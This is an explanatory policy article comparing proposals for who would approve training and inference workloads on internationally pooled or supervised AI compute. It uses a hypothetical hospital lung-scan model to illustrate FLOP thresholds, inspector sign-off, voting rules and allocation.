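# Who Approves Permitted Workloads on Internationally Pooled AI Compute

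## What is pooled AI compute, and what would have to be approved?

Pooled AI compute is a stock of advanced AI chips that several states own jointly or keep in facilities under joint supervision. Some advocates want to prevent anyone from building dangerous AI systems, while others want to help countries that cannot afford enough chips on their own. Either way, an approving body with a council and a staff has to decide which jobs, or workloads, may run on the chips.

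No such pool exists as of December 2026. European states run some supercomputers jointly, mostly for researchers and smaller firms, but no international body decides which of the world's advanced AI systems may go ahead. Predictions of how such a body would behave have to rely on treaty drafts, the practice of national governments, and institutions that ration other scarce resources, such as telescope time.

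### Compute and how to measure it

Compute is processing capacity, mainly in the form of specialised chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) counts compute, data and algorithms as the technical inputs to AI, and argues that compute is the easiest to govern. People can copy data, algorithms and finished models at almost no cost, but chips are physical objects that come from a few suppliers, and thousands of them in one building draw a noticeable amount of power. A chip's owner can also stop other people from using it, a property the paper calls excludability. An approving body would depend on excludability, because a job cannot run in a machine room if the people who control the room refuse it.

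Developers use the chips for training and inference. In training, they feed a model large amounts of data and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A training run is any computation that sets or changes those parameters, including fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model with a smaller set of data, and reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to how well its attempts score. Inference is running a finished model to produce outputs, such as an answer to a user's question, without changing its parameters.

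The size of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes, each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The usual unit for the capacity of a group of chips is the H100-equivalent, named after Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, a common number format in AI work. FLOP relate to H100-equivalents roughly as distance relates to speed.

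*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so if we assume that an H100 runs at half its rated speed, a single one would need about 250 years to do this training. Sixteen H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025 by Scher and colleagues' estimate, would need 16 years, and a thousand would need three months. This is why plans to control AI through compute focus on large clusters and mostly leave small ones alone.

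### Three kinds of pool

Writers on the subject use similar words for quite different arrangements, and the approving body would have a different job in each.

One arrangement moves private chips into supervised sites. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, have drafted an agreement under which nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant mechanisms that could do part of the checking. A company could still own its chips and rent them out, as cloud providers do now, while inspectors checked what ran on them. The approving body would decide which workloads could run, and the owner would still choose its customers and set its prices.

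States could instead own a facility jointly. Sastry and colleagues list a joint AI "megaproject" among the possible uses of compute policy, though they disagree widely among themselves about which of their options would be desirable. Uppsala University (2026) presented a more recent version in August, in a memo on what it calls AI bridge powers, meaning mid-sized economies. Such a country can adopt foreign frontier systems (the most capable ones) and depend on the states that control them, or hold back and risk falling permanently behind, both economically and militarily. The memo proposes that these countries pool compute, energy, talent and data to build competitive models of their own. The partners would have a large training job waiting from the first day, so an outside applicant would be competing with the facility's owners for compute. The approving body would also have to judge the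 workloads of the governments that pay for it, which is an awkward position for any safety reviewer.

The remaining kind is capacity that states contribute for others to use. At an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026, participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies together give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work. The proposal, as reported in Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), did not specify who would own the chips or how users would be chosen. Because the aim is access, the people running such a pool would probably worry more about long waits than about catastrophic workloads.

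Real institutions might combine these. Scher and colleagues suggest that access to AI infrastructure for allowed uses could help persuade reluctant states to join their agreement. If the coalition offered that access, its system of supervision would also allocate capacity, and officials would need a way to choose who got it.

### Permission, allocation and eligibility

"Approval" can mean deciding which states, firms or people may apply (eligibility), whether a particular workload is safe or lawful enough to run (permission), or how much of the limited capacity each permitted applicant receives (allocation).

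An imaginary applicant might be a team at a university hospital that wants to train a model to read chest scans and clinical notes and flag early signs of lung disease. The model would have 8 billion parameters and learn from a trillion tokens, which are small fragments of text or image. Training takes six operations per parameter per token by a common rule of thumb, for a total of 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, or about a hundredth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. At half their rated speed, 64 H100s would finish in two and a half weeks, so the team would ask the computing centre for about 27,000 chip-hours.

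Staff check eligibility before anybody reads the medical case. They check whether the university is in a member state, and whether a university may apply in its own name or needs a sponsoring state (a government that backs the application). They may also have to decide what to do about a doctoral student with a passport from a country outside the pool. A restriction on who may log in can stop a hospital's model as easily as a weapons laboratory's. National governments already make such decisions on their own. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued rules that restrict remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and two Chinese ministries objected.

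If the team is eligible to apply, reviewers then decide whether to permit the workload itself. The decision depends partly on the workload's size. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, for instance, a run of 4.8 × 10²² FLOP would need approval and monitoring, while a much smaller one would need neither. Reviewers might also ask whether the hospital may lawfully use its patients' records for this purpose, and whether a model that has learned a lot about lung infections could help someone cause them. They could attach conditions, such as requiring the team to keep the trained model's parameters private. Permission alone would not give the team any chips.

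Allocation decides how much compute the team gets. If applicants have together asked for three times what the pool can supply, a committee might offer the team 9,000 chip-hours instead of 27,000. The team could then shrink the model, cut the data or wait for the next round, but any of these may spoil the project. For example, a model trained on a third of the scans may miss the rare cases that would have made it useful. A redesigned run would also differ from the workload the reviewers permitted, so the team may have to go back to them. On supervised private chips, no committee would be involved at this stage; the owner would quote a price and the university would decide whether to pay it.

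The hospital will then want to use the model it has built. Inference takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, so a 500-word report on one patient takes around 10¹³ FLOP, and the hospital could produce about four billion such reports with the compute used for the training run. One hospital's use is therefore small, but it is permanent, and a committee that allocates capacity in one-off grants could easily forget to leave room for it.

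The separation matters because the decisions call for different judges. Whether a model could help someone spread a disease is a technical question. Whether lung scans deserve more machine time than crop forecasts is partly a scientific question and partly a question of whose needs come first. Choosing members is a political decision. The separation also matters because officials can disguise one kind of refusal as another. If they wanted to keep out a rival's universities without admitting it, they could find fault with the safety case or leave the application at the back of the queue year after year. The result would look the same to the applicant, because the job would not run in any of these cases.

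Sastry and colleagues use "allocation" more broadly, to mean the ability to influence which AI systems get built, when and by whom. This covers all three decisions, and a single body that made them for most of the world's advanced chips would have a great deal of that ability. Sastry and colleagues count the concentration of power among the main risks of governing AI through compute. As one safeguard, they recommend exempting small-scale computing from the controls.

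### Where governments stand in December 2026

Governments are discussing international oversight of AI much more seriously than shared chips. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal with about twenty other leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to accept mandatory testing before they deploy a model, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, according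 to the Turkish broadcaster A News. Such an institution might one day verify what runs on other people's chips, but the leaders did not propose that it hold any chips itself.

The appeal is not binding. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list at its launch. More than 30 countries had signed by mid-October, according to Komaitis's *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (2026). Komaitis supports the testing but doubts the institution. He would rather connect many national and regional centres of expertise, roughly as separate organisations look after separate parts of the internet.

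On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter with a narrower request. They want an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to keep a registry of serious security incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Their letter does not address the ownership or sharing of compute either.

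The main obstacle is US opposition to global regulation of AI. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation," Donald Trump told other leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). When Trump met Xi Jinping that day, Xi asked that their countries coordinate against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control. China's foreign ministry said that Trump also called for cooperation, but its account describes no specific safety mechanism, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) noted. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, later said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according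 to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

All this counts heavily against supervised private chips in the near term, since the agreement Scher and colleagues propose is built around a coalition led by the United States and China. They concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. The two pools that do not need US consent seem somewhat more likely, although their members would still have to find a supplier to buy the chips from.

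Diplomacy has moved a little since Shenzhen. Four days later in Bridgetown, UN secretary-general António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Xinhua reported. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the proposal. China has meanwhile gathered signatures for its own World AI Cooperation Organisation. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reported 29 founding states in July, and Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) reported 38 members by late November. The Klerk.ru article describes the organisation's work as exchanging technology, aligning national strategies and running joint research, and does not mention a shared stock of chips.

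In the newest development, the White House met in early December with the AI companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump in September. The companies want the independent committee that will judge their compliance to hold its first meeting by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The committee will oversee the companies' own control teams, so the companies will still decide what runs on the chips.

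## Who would decide under the proposals made so far?

Several groups have published plans that would give someone other than the owner of AI chips a say in what runs on them. Some include draft treaty articles detailed enough to set the number of days an official has to answer, while OpenAI has presented its ideas in posts and interviews. No government has adopted any of these plans.

The hospital team's training run for its lung model, at 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, is large enough to need approval under some of the plans and far too small to need it under others.

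### Two governments, each with a veto

The proposed agreement that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025 has the most detailed procedure. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement, set policy and the budget, and appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body. That body's staff would track the chips and check what ran on them. The owner of a small cluster of chips might have to move it into a larger monitored centre and use it remotely.

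The two governments could adopt decisions only by consensus, and either could veto any decision by the technical body. They could invite other states to join their debates and see sensitive information, but those states could not vote and would not have to contribute to the regular budget, which only council members fund. Scher and colleagues leave room for more council members but want to keep the number small so that the council can change the rules quickly.

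A Director-General would run the technical body for a four-year term, renewable once, and the council could recall them early. If recall needs consensus like other council decisions, a Director-General who had lost the trust of one superpower could stay in office as long as the other was satisfied. The dissatisfied government could still veto the Director-General's decisions one by one, so the technical body would probably get very little done.

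In an emergency, the Director-General could act alone if waiting would create a security risk. For example, if researchers found a way to train dangerous models with a tenth of the usual compute, the Director-General could lower the limits on training runs the same day. The Director-General could also change the size of cluster that needs monitoring or the boundaries of restricted research. These changes would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved them. The governments might well need longer than that to agree on a technical question, so a developer who disliked a new limit could wait for it to lapse.

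Individual jobs go through a separate procedure. Before the hospital's run could start, its government would have to send the technical body the training code, the training data and an estimate of the FLOP it would use. The body's staff would examine the data under supervision and could refuse the run if they did not see enough of it. This may be a problem for a hospital with confidential scans. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site at the computing centre, would then have to approve the run in writing. They would check that the code used only techniques from an approved list, and either of them could demand changes or withhold approval. Once training began, the technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it showed worrying abilities.

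A hospital in Nairobi would need the signatures of two foreign governments to train a model on Kenyan scans, because the article names the United States and China as the countries whose inspectors sign. A state that later joined the council would gain a veto over the rules but no signature on individual jobs, unless the members amended the text. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, amendments require consensus.

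The hospital's one way to avoid this is an exception. The technical body may create exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, provided that the Director-General considers them safe and neither government objects. A medical run could then be presumed approved. Much of the harmless work would probably need such exceptions, since otherwise two inspectors would have to visit the site of every mid-sized training run in the world.

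The design makes refusal easy and approval hard, which is reasonable if the purpose is to prevent anyone from building superintelligence and neither government would trust the other to check alone. But either government could also use its veto in a trade dispute. If an American inspector held up a Chinese company's run without a good reason, the Chinese inspector could hold up an American one, and the fear of retaliation might deter both from misusing the veto. Applicants from countries without an inspector, such as Brazil or Kenya, would not have that protection.

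### A council of fifteen

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would spread the power much more widely. It appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. All member states would meet in a conference with one vote each. The conference would elect ten of the fifteen members of an Executive Council, and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold the remaining seats. Each council member would have one vote and no veto. Most decisions would need a simple majority, but appointing or recalling the Director-General would need two thirds.

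With these numbers, the ten elected states could exempt a whole class of training runs from the limits even if all five permanent members objected, as long as the Director-General considered the runs safe. Emergency changes would also be easier to keep. The Director-General could again act alone for thirty days, after which a majority of the members present and voting could keep the change in force. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough.

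The biggest difference for the hospital would be in its own application, which would need no inspector's signature and would count as approved if the agency's staff did not respond within thirty days. This protection is limited because the staff can extend the deadline as often as they like by giving notice, and the hospital's government could then only appeal to the Director-General or the council about excessive delay. The default still matters when the office has too few people, because a forgotten application would go ahead under this treaty but remain unapproved under the agreement by Scher and colleagues.

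Smaller countries would presumably prefer the council of fifteen, but it is hard to imagine either Washington or Beijing accepting it. Scher and colleagues defend their two-member council on the grounds that no agreement would work without both countries. The text on the website is meant as an illustration, its numbers are best guesses, and its writers claim no expertise in international law.

### A single permitted developer

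Some proposals would let one international laboratory do AI work that is banned everywhere else. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a secure facility that would be the only place in the world allowed to train a model using more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Its eventual aim would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Member states would ban larger runs on their own territory and order cloud providers to refuse them.

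The hospital's run is about one-twentieth of this limit, and Hausenloy and colleagues want specialised systems such as medical imaging to continue as before. The consortium would not review the hospital's work. Unlike the approving bodies above, it would mainly decide on its own projects.

It is unclear who inside the consortium would make these decisions. Hausenloy and colleagues discuss selecting researchers by expertise, conflicts of interest, security checks and nationality, and they suggest Singapore as a possible location. They do not describe a council, a voting rule or a procedure for starting a training run. *Taking control* (2023), another proposal for the same consortium, would let new work begin once world leaders and AI experts had judged it safe and beneficial. If the leaders and experts disagreed, as they may well do, it would matter a great deal who made the final decision.

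Hausenloy and colleagues mention in a footnote that the consortium could also have a "compute bank", a central pool of processing power that outsiders would use remotely while staff monitored their activity. Of these plans, this comes closest to a shared pool that a hospital could apply to use, but the footnote gives no rule for choosing users.

### Votes in proportion to investment

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, proposes a much more precise voting rule. The paper takes Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, as its model. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* explains that Intelsat members' votes depended on how much they used the system. "Intelsat for AGI" would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands,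 Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would jointly finance the project, hire one or more AI companies to develop the models, and agree to stop frontier training elsewhere. Half the computing would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries.

Voting power would depend on investment. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares, and the other founders would hold 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that obey the rules, whether or not they join. The project would sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages to new members, including companies. Companies would share in the profits but have no vote.

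Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them by itself. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). Founders acting together would have 67 per cent of the shares, which is only just enough. If companies bought their full 23 per cent, which carries no vote, and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, and so would have two thirds of the votes by itself. It would then need only the agreement of five other founders, a condition that the draft treaty attached to the note leaves out.

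Forethought's examples of major decisions concern a model's basic aims, the release of its parameters and its deployment. Starting a training run is not among them, so the United States could presumably order one with its own votes, but the run would have to comply with a safety policy approved by two thirds of the votes.

The other founders would also have physical safeguards. Their leaders would have access to kill switches at the data centres, and the project would encrypt each model's parameters and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use the model unless two thirds of the founders agreed. These safeguards may restrain Washington more than the votes do, because a government that had decided to seize the project would be unlikely to respect voting shares. A milder version would give each founder its own part of the chips, which it could destroy if the others broke the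 agreement.

The hospital could keep its model, since it is not near the frontier. If its country stayed outside the project but agreed not to train frontier models, the hospital could also buy cheap, restricted access to the project's finished systems.

The plan gives the United States a majority for the sake of feasibility, because Forethought expects that the country would otherwise build AGI alone. Forethought concedes that a group of nine rich countries is unjust to most of the world's population. It published the note as unfinished work whose specifics are probably wrong.

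### Should a consortium be exempt from the limits?

Scher and colleagues reject joint AI projects because a limit on training that exempts one developer does not protect people from that developer. The danger they fear comes from training methods that produce systems whose workings nobody understands. They argue that nobody, including regulators and international bodies, knows how to align advanced AI, which means making it reliably pursue what people want. If a multinational laboratory lost control of such a system, the system would be as dangerous as a company's, despite the laboratory's international staff and good intentions.

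An exemption could even increase the danger, because the consortium would gather the best researchers and the most chips in one place. Under Forethought's plan, for example, the project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. The aim is to get far enough ahead of everyone else to be able to slow down at critical moments, and Forethought accepts that AGI would arrive sooner as a result.

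Hausenloy and colleagues propose a more cautious laboratory. The consortium would begin with models no more capable than existing ones and try to prove them safe. If it succeeded, it would make them slightly more capable, and if it failed, it would stop building and wait for a scientific breakthrough. A laboratory without lawful competitors would lose much less by stopping than a company would. When OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models for safety work in September 2026, it complained afterwards about the competitive disadvantage, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

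This answers the worry about racing quite well. It is less convincing about accidents, because the consortium would have to recognise its own failures. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that they have little empirical evidence for the safer designs they hope to find, and they do not say who would judge the proof. Researchers who want to continue their work would have a reason to accept a weak proof, and so would member states waiting for the scientific and economic benefits the consortium promises.

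The two sides are closer than they appear. Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored development project that proceeds with due caution as one possible condition for lifting their restrictions. They want the field of alignment research to have years of success first, whereas Hausenloy and colleagues expect the consortium to do much of that research. The objection therefore seems decisive against a consortium that approves its own runs. It is weaker against one that needs an independent reviewer's permission before training each larger model, but none of the consortium plans sets up such a reviewer.

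### National regulators and company boards

The builder and the reviewer are easier to separate if national governments do the reviewing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes four institutions that could grow out of existing national rules. In the first, a company would notify its government before a frontier training run and later have to submit a structured argument that the run was acceptably safe. Eventually a national regulator might have to approve each run in advance, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

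An International AI Agency would check the national systems. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, states without a certified system could not import advanced chips. A partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies could carry out the frontier training runs in highly secure facilities.

Belfield sets the threshold for extra scrutiny at 10²⁶ FLOP, about two thousand times the size of the hospital's run. Regulators would see only a few companies, each once or twice a year, and could spend months on a single application. The two-inspector system would have to handle far more cases.

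The arrangement depends heavily on the quality of the national regulators. The international agency would certify a country's system, but a careless regulator could approve a dangerous run long before the agency withdrew its certificate. The threat to cut off chips would also have little effect on a country that makes its own. If the partnership went ahead, American officials might have to review a project that their own government led.

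The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a smaller change, the Open Global Investment model, which would leave the development of AGI to one or more companies and encourage people and governments around the world to buy shares in them. The companies would have stronger internal governance and protection against expropriation, and would operate within a framework for responsible development that a government defines. International agreements could supplement this where desirable and feasible.

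Bostrom considers the model practical, especially if AGI is only a few years away, because it can start from existing companies. A foreign government that bought shares would receive part of the profits, but shareholders normally elect directors and do not vote on individual training runs. The company's management would decide what to run, and any outside approval would depend on the government that set the framework. If the leading companies remained in the United States, that would mostly be the US government.

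### OpenAI's proposals in 2026

OpenAI has changed its emphasis several times this year. In May its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, suggested a worldwide body that could include China and resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). A month later OpenAI wrote in a plan of its own that there should ultimately be an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI efforts and enable the world to slow frontier development when necessary. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote the plan, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

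In July, Altman described a forum led by the United States that would set standards, assess risks and act as a check on the AI companies. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it would also make the technology available to nations and companies that took part and followed the rules. The forum would therefore decide who was eligible, which would give the United States considerable influence over everyone who wanted access.

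By September OpenAI was more cautious about approval. Its proposed international standards would not automatically create licences, compulsory reviews before release or approval requirements, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. But that month OpenAI also promised to advocate international approaches to deciding when and how development should slow or stop.

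The most recent proposal, from 30 November, comes closer to a permit. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want the industry to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities. According to Anews, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, and the main question at the first would be whether it could reliably monitor its model. It remains unclear how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

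The effect of requiring a developer to demonstrate its safeguards would depend heavily on who judged them. Competitors judging each other might approve too easily or use the process against a newcomer. If a public body judged the safeguards and could refuse approval, the requirement would in practice be a licence, even if it were called something else.

The proposed metric also has problems. OpenAI wants to use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other tests. InfoCom reported that Pachocki acknowledges the scores are difficult to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning, and that outsiders cannot verify the scores OpenAI has published. A reviewer would struggle to justify refusing a training run based on a score that only the applicant can calculate.

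### The plans side by side

Most of these proposals treat approval as a safety question and barely address scarcity, so the table's last column includes gaps in allocation as well as permission.

| Plan | Who owns the chips | Who decides the rules, and how | Who signs off a job | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Existing owners, in monitored sites | US and China, by consensus | One inspector from each of the two countries | How long inspectors may take; the full grounds for refusal |
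| If Anyone Builds It | Existing owners, in monitored sites | Fifteen states, mostly by majority | Agency staff; silence for 30 days counts as approval | What test a run below the limit must pass |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | The consortium, for its own work | No council or voting rule | No named person or organ | Who judges that a model is safe; who may use the compute bank |
| Forethought | The project; in one variant, each founder owns a part | Member states, with votes by investment | Presumably a simple majority, which the US holds | Who reviews each run before it starts |
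| Belfield | Companies, and a partnership for frontier training | National governments, under an international agency | A national regulator, at a later stage | How much risk is too much |
| Bostrom | Companies with shareholders worldwide | Company boards, within a government's framework | Company management, unless that government requires more | Whether anyone outside the company reviews a run |
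| OpenAI | Companies | An international body or forum, with no settled form | Nobody yet; developers must demonstrate safeguards | Who enforces the limits; what governments do |

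## Which training runs would reviewers allow?

Scher and colleagues propose the most detailed rules for individual training runs, sorting them mainly by size. A developer could carry out any run below 10²² FLOP without telling anybody. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need advance approval and monitoring. The agreement would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP unless the technical body made an exception.

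A lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, which is further training of an existing model. By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers have published the parameters of many of these, so no treaty could stop people from running them. The agreement would let people keep using old models of any size, but the lower ceiling is there to stop them from making those models much stronger.

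These ceilings are low by current standards. One of OpenAI's downloadable models, gpt-oss-120B, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, five times the maximum. A run at the maximum would cost around a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*.

Since anyone could keep up to 16 H100s outside the monitored facilities, it matters how far a developer could get with them. At half their rated speed, they perform

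16 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.5 ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

At this rate they reach 10²² FLOP in about 15 days and 10²⁴ in about four years. Developers can also train with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast, so Scher and colleagues use figures of about a week and two years. (They count every 8-bit operation in full, so a developer gains time but no extra allowance.)

Few developers would wait two years for a model, and somebody might notice the run in the meantime. The lower limits are much easier to break. Using 8-bit numbers, the same chips would pass the post-training limit in about ten weeks and could finish the hospital's run of 4.8 × 10²² FLOP in about five weeks. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably could not monitor clusters of this size reliably. Below the top limit, the rules would therefore depend partly on developers' honesty and on colleagues reporting violations.

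### The hospital's application

The FLOP estimate that the hospital files with its code and data is harder to make than it looks, because Scher and colleagues also define a large search for the best training settings as a training run. If the team first trained twenty small versions of the model at 10²¹ FLOP each, the search would total 2 × 10²² FLOP and would presumably need its own approval.

The technical body's staff could read the scans and clinical notes at the computing centre or through a secure connection. The centre would log their access and protect the data against copying, and inspectors could not remove storage devices. Staff could also ask for any other documents they wanted.

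The two inspectors would check the code against the whitelist of techniques, which could cover the design of the neural network, the procedure that adjusts its parameters, and the way the team selects its data. MIRI expects the list to contain methods from before the agreement, since a newer one would suggest that somebody had done banned research. If the hospital's researchers had found a better way to train a model on scans and notes together, they would have to leave it out or persuade the technical body to add it to the list, and either government could veto the addition.

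Training runs rarely go exactly to plan, so the technical body would approve some small changes in advance, perhaps a lower learning rate if the model became unstable. The team would report these changes as it made them. For any other change, it would probably have to pause the run and ask for approval, leaving its 64 rented chips idle. Inspectors would use methods such as cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared jobs to check that the chips ran only what the team had declared.

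If staff ordered a pause after testing a checkpoint (a saved copy of the partly trained model), the pause would last until they considered it safe to continue. The order could cover a whole class of runs, so the hospital might have to stop because of something staff found in another team's model. The grounds for a pause are "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", but Scher and colleagues do not define "worrisome", so it is unclear whether a lung model that turned out to know a lot about infectious diseases would qualify.

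The technical body could also test the finished model, mainly to learn whether its limits were still set at the right level. Other governments could not use the model without the hospital's permission, but the body would share information about the run with Washington and Beijing. Under If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article IV*, by contrast, the agency would keep information about declared runs confidential unless it found a violation. The hospital would surely prefer this, but a government that did not trust the agency would want to see the information for itself.

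### What a FLOP count misses

MIRI would rather limit what models can do, but developers only learn what a model can do after training it, when it may be too late to contain a dangerous system. Developers can estimate a training run's FLOP before it starts, and outsiders can check the total by monitoring the chips. More compute also tends to produce a more capable model, at least when the algorithms and data stay the same.

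*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) likewise calls compute thresholds one of the best available ways to identify models that may be risky and need further scrutiny, but warns against treating a threshold as an end in itself. The 10²² limit fits this advice because it only determines which runs the inspectors examine. The 10²⁴ limit fits it less well because runs above it are prohibited unless the technical body makes an exception.

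Algorithms and data change, however. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed for a given level of ability about sevenfold, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. A model can also improve through post-training or by reasoning for longer before it answers, and researchers understand less well how compute affects these gains. A small model can also learn from text written by a much larger one. Producing that text counts as inference, so the small model's total training compute would hardly show where its abilities came from.

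The hospital could exploit this without intending to evade review. Instead of training its own model, it could download one with 70 billion parameters and fine-tune it on 20 billion tokens of clinical text. This takes 8.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below the limit for approval, so no inspector would come. But if the original developer had used 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the downloaded model would have been trained with about a hundred times as much compute as the model that needed two inspectors' signatures. It would probably be more capable, in medicine and everything else.

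FLOP also don't measure what a model learns, and a small model that has learned to design viruses could be far more dangerous than a huge one that forecasts rain.

### When is a model narrow?

The agreement would permit research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, as long as it did not advance general cognitive abilities towards superintelligence. The hospital's model has a narrow purpose, but it may not clearly qualify because its training could give it broader abilities. No single hospital has anything close to a trillion tokens of clinical notes and scans, so the team would probably take most of the training data from textbooks, journals and ordinary writing. A model that learns enough language to follow a hurried doctor's notes may also be able to summarise a contract or write a little code.

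Reviewers could look at the mix of data, test the model on tasks unrelated to medicine, or check whether it produces free text or only chooses from a fixed list of findings. But Scher and colleagues provide no measure of generality, so one inspector might approve the run while another demanded that the team remove the ordinary writing, and neither would clearly be wrong. Removing that writing could make the model worse at reading notes. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, where he presented a treaty proposal, Scher (2025) acknowledged that it is hard to distinguish benign AI work from dangerous work.

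The distinction would matter even more to large companies. The exception for medical technology can allow supervised runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, so a company that wanted to train a powerful general assistant would have a strong incentive to call it a medical one. After reviewers had approved a few such requests, its competitors would do the same. Reviewers could respond by making very few exceptions, but then they would also turn away honest applicants.

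The rules could depend less on a training run's purpose. *Article VIII* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies restricts improvements to the methods behind frontier models if they make models more capable or AI work more efficient, whether or not the aim is a general system. Reviewers would have less to argue about, but the rule could restrict the hospital's better training method just because frontier developers might use it too.

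### Size, technique, purpose and tested capability

Scher and colleagues combine limits on a training run's size with rules about its technique and purpose, and they use tests to decide whether the run may continue. If reviewers relied on only one of these criteria, their mistakes would depend on which one they used, as these imaginary runs show.

| Imaginary run | Size | Technique | Purpose | Tested capability |
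|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an open model to write malware, 10²¹ FLOP | Goes ahead without review | Passes, because the methods are ordinary | Fails, if the developer is honest | Fails, but only once the model exists |
| A weather model, 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| A general assistant trained with a new and far more efficient algorithm, 5 × 10²³ FLOP | Goes to review, though it may be stronger than larger models | Fails | Depends on the reviewers' view of general models | Fails, if testers find the dangerous ability |
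| A lung model trained with a new method for scans, 4.8 × 10²² FLOP | Goes to review | Fails | Passes | Passes |

Tests would give the fewest wrong answers if they worked well, but MIRI thinks that, as of 2026, AI capabilities are still advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test them. Testers can miss an ability because they prompted the model in the wrong way, or because the ability only appears when the model works with other systems. A model may therefore pass only because the testers did not look hard enough, though a failed test is still good evidence of danger.

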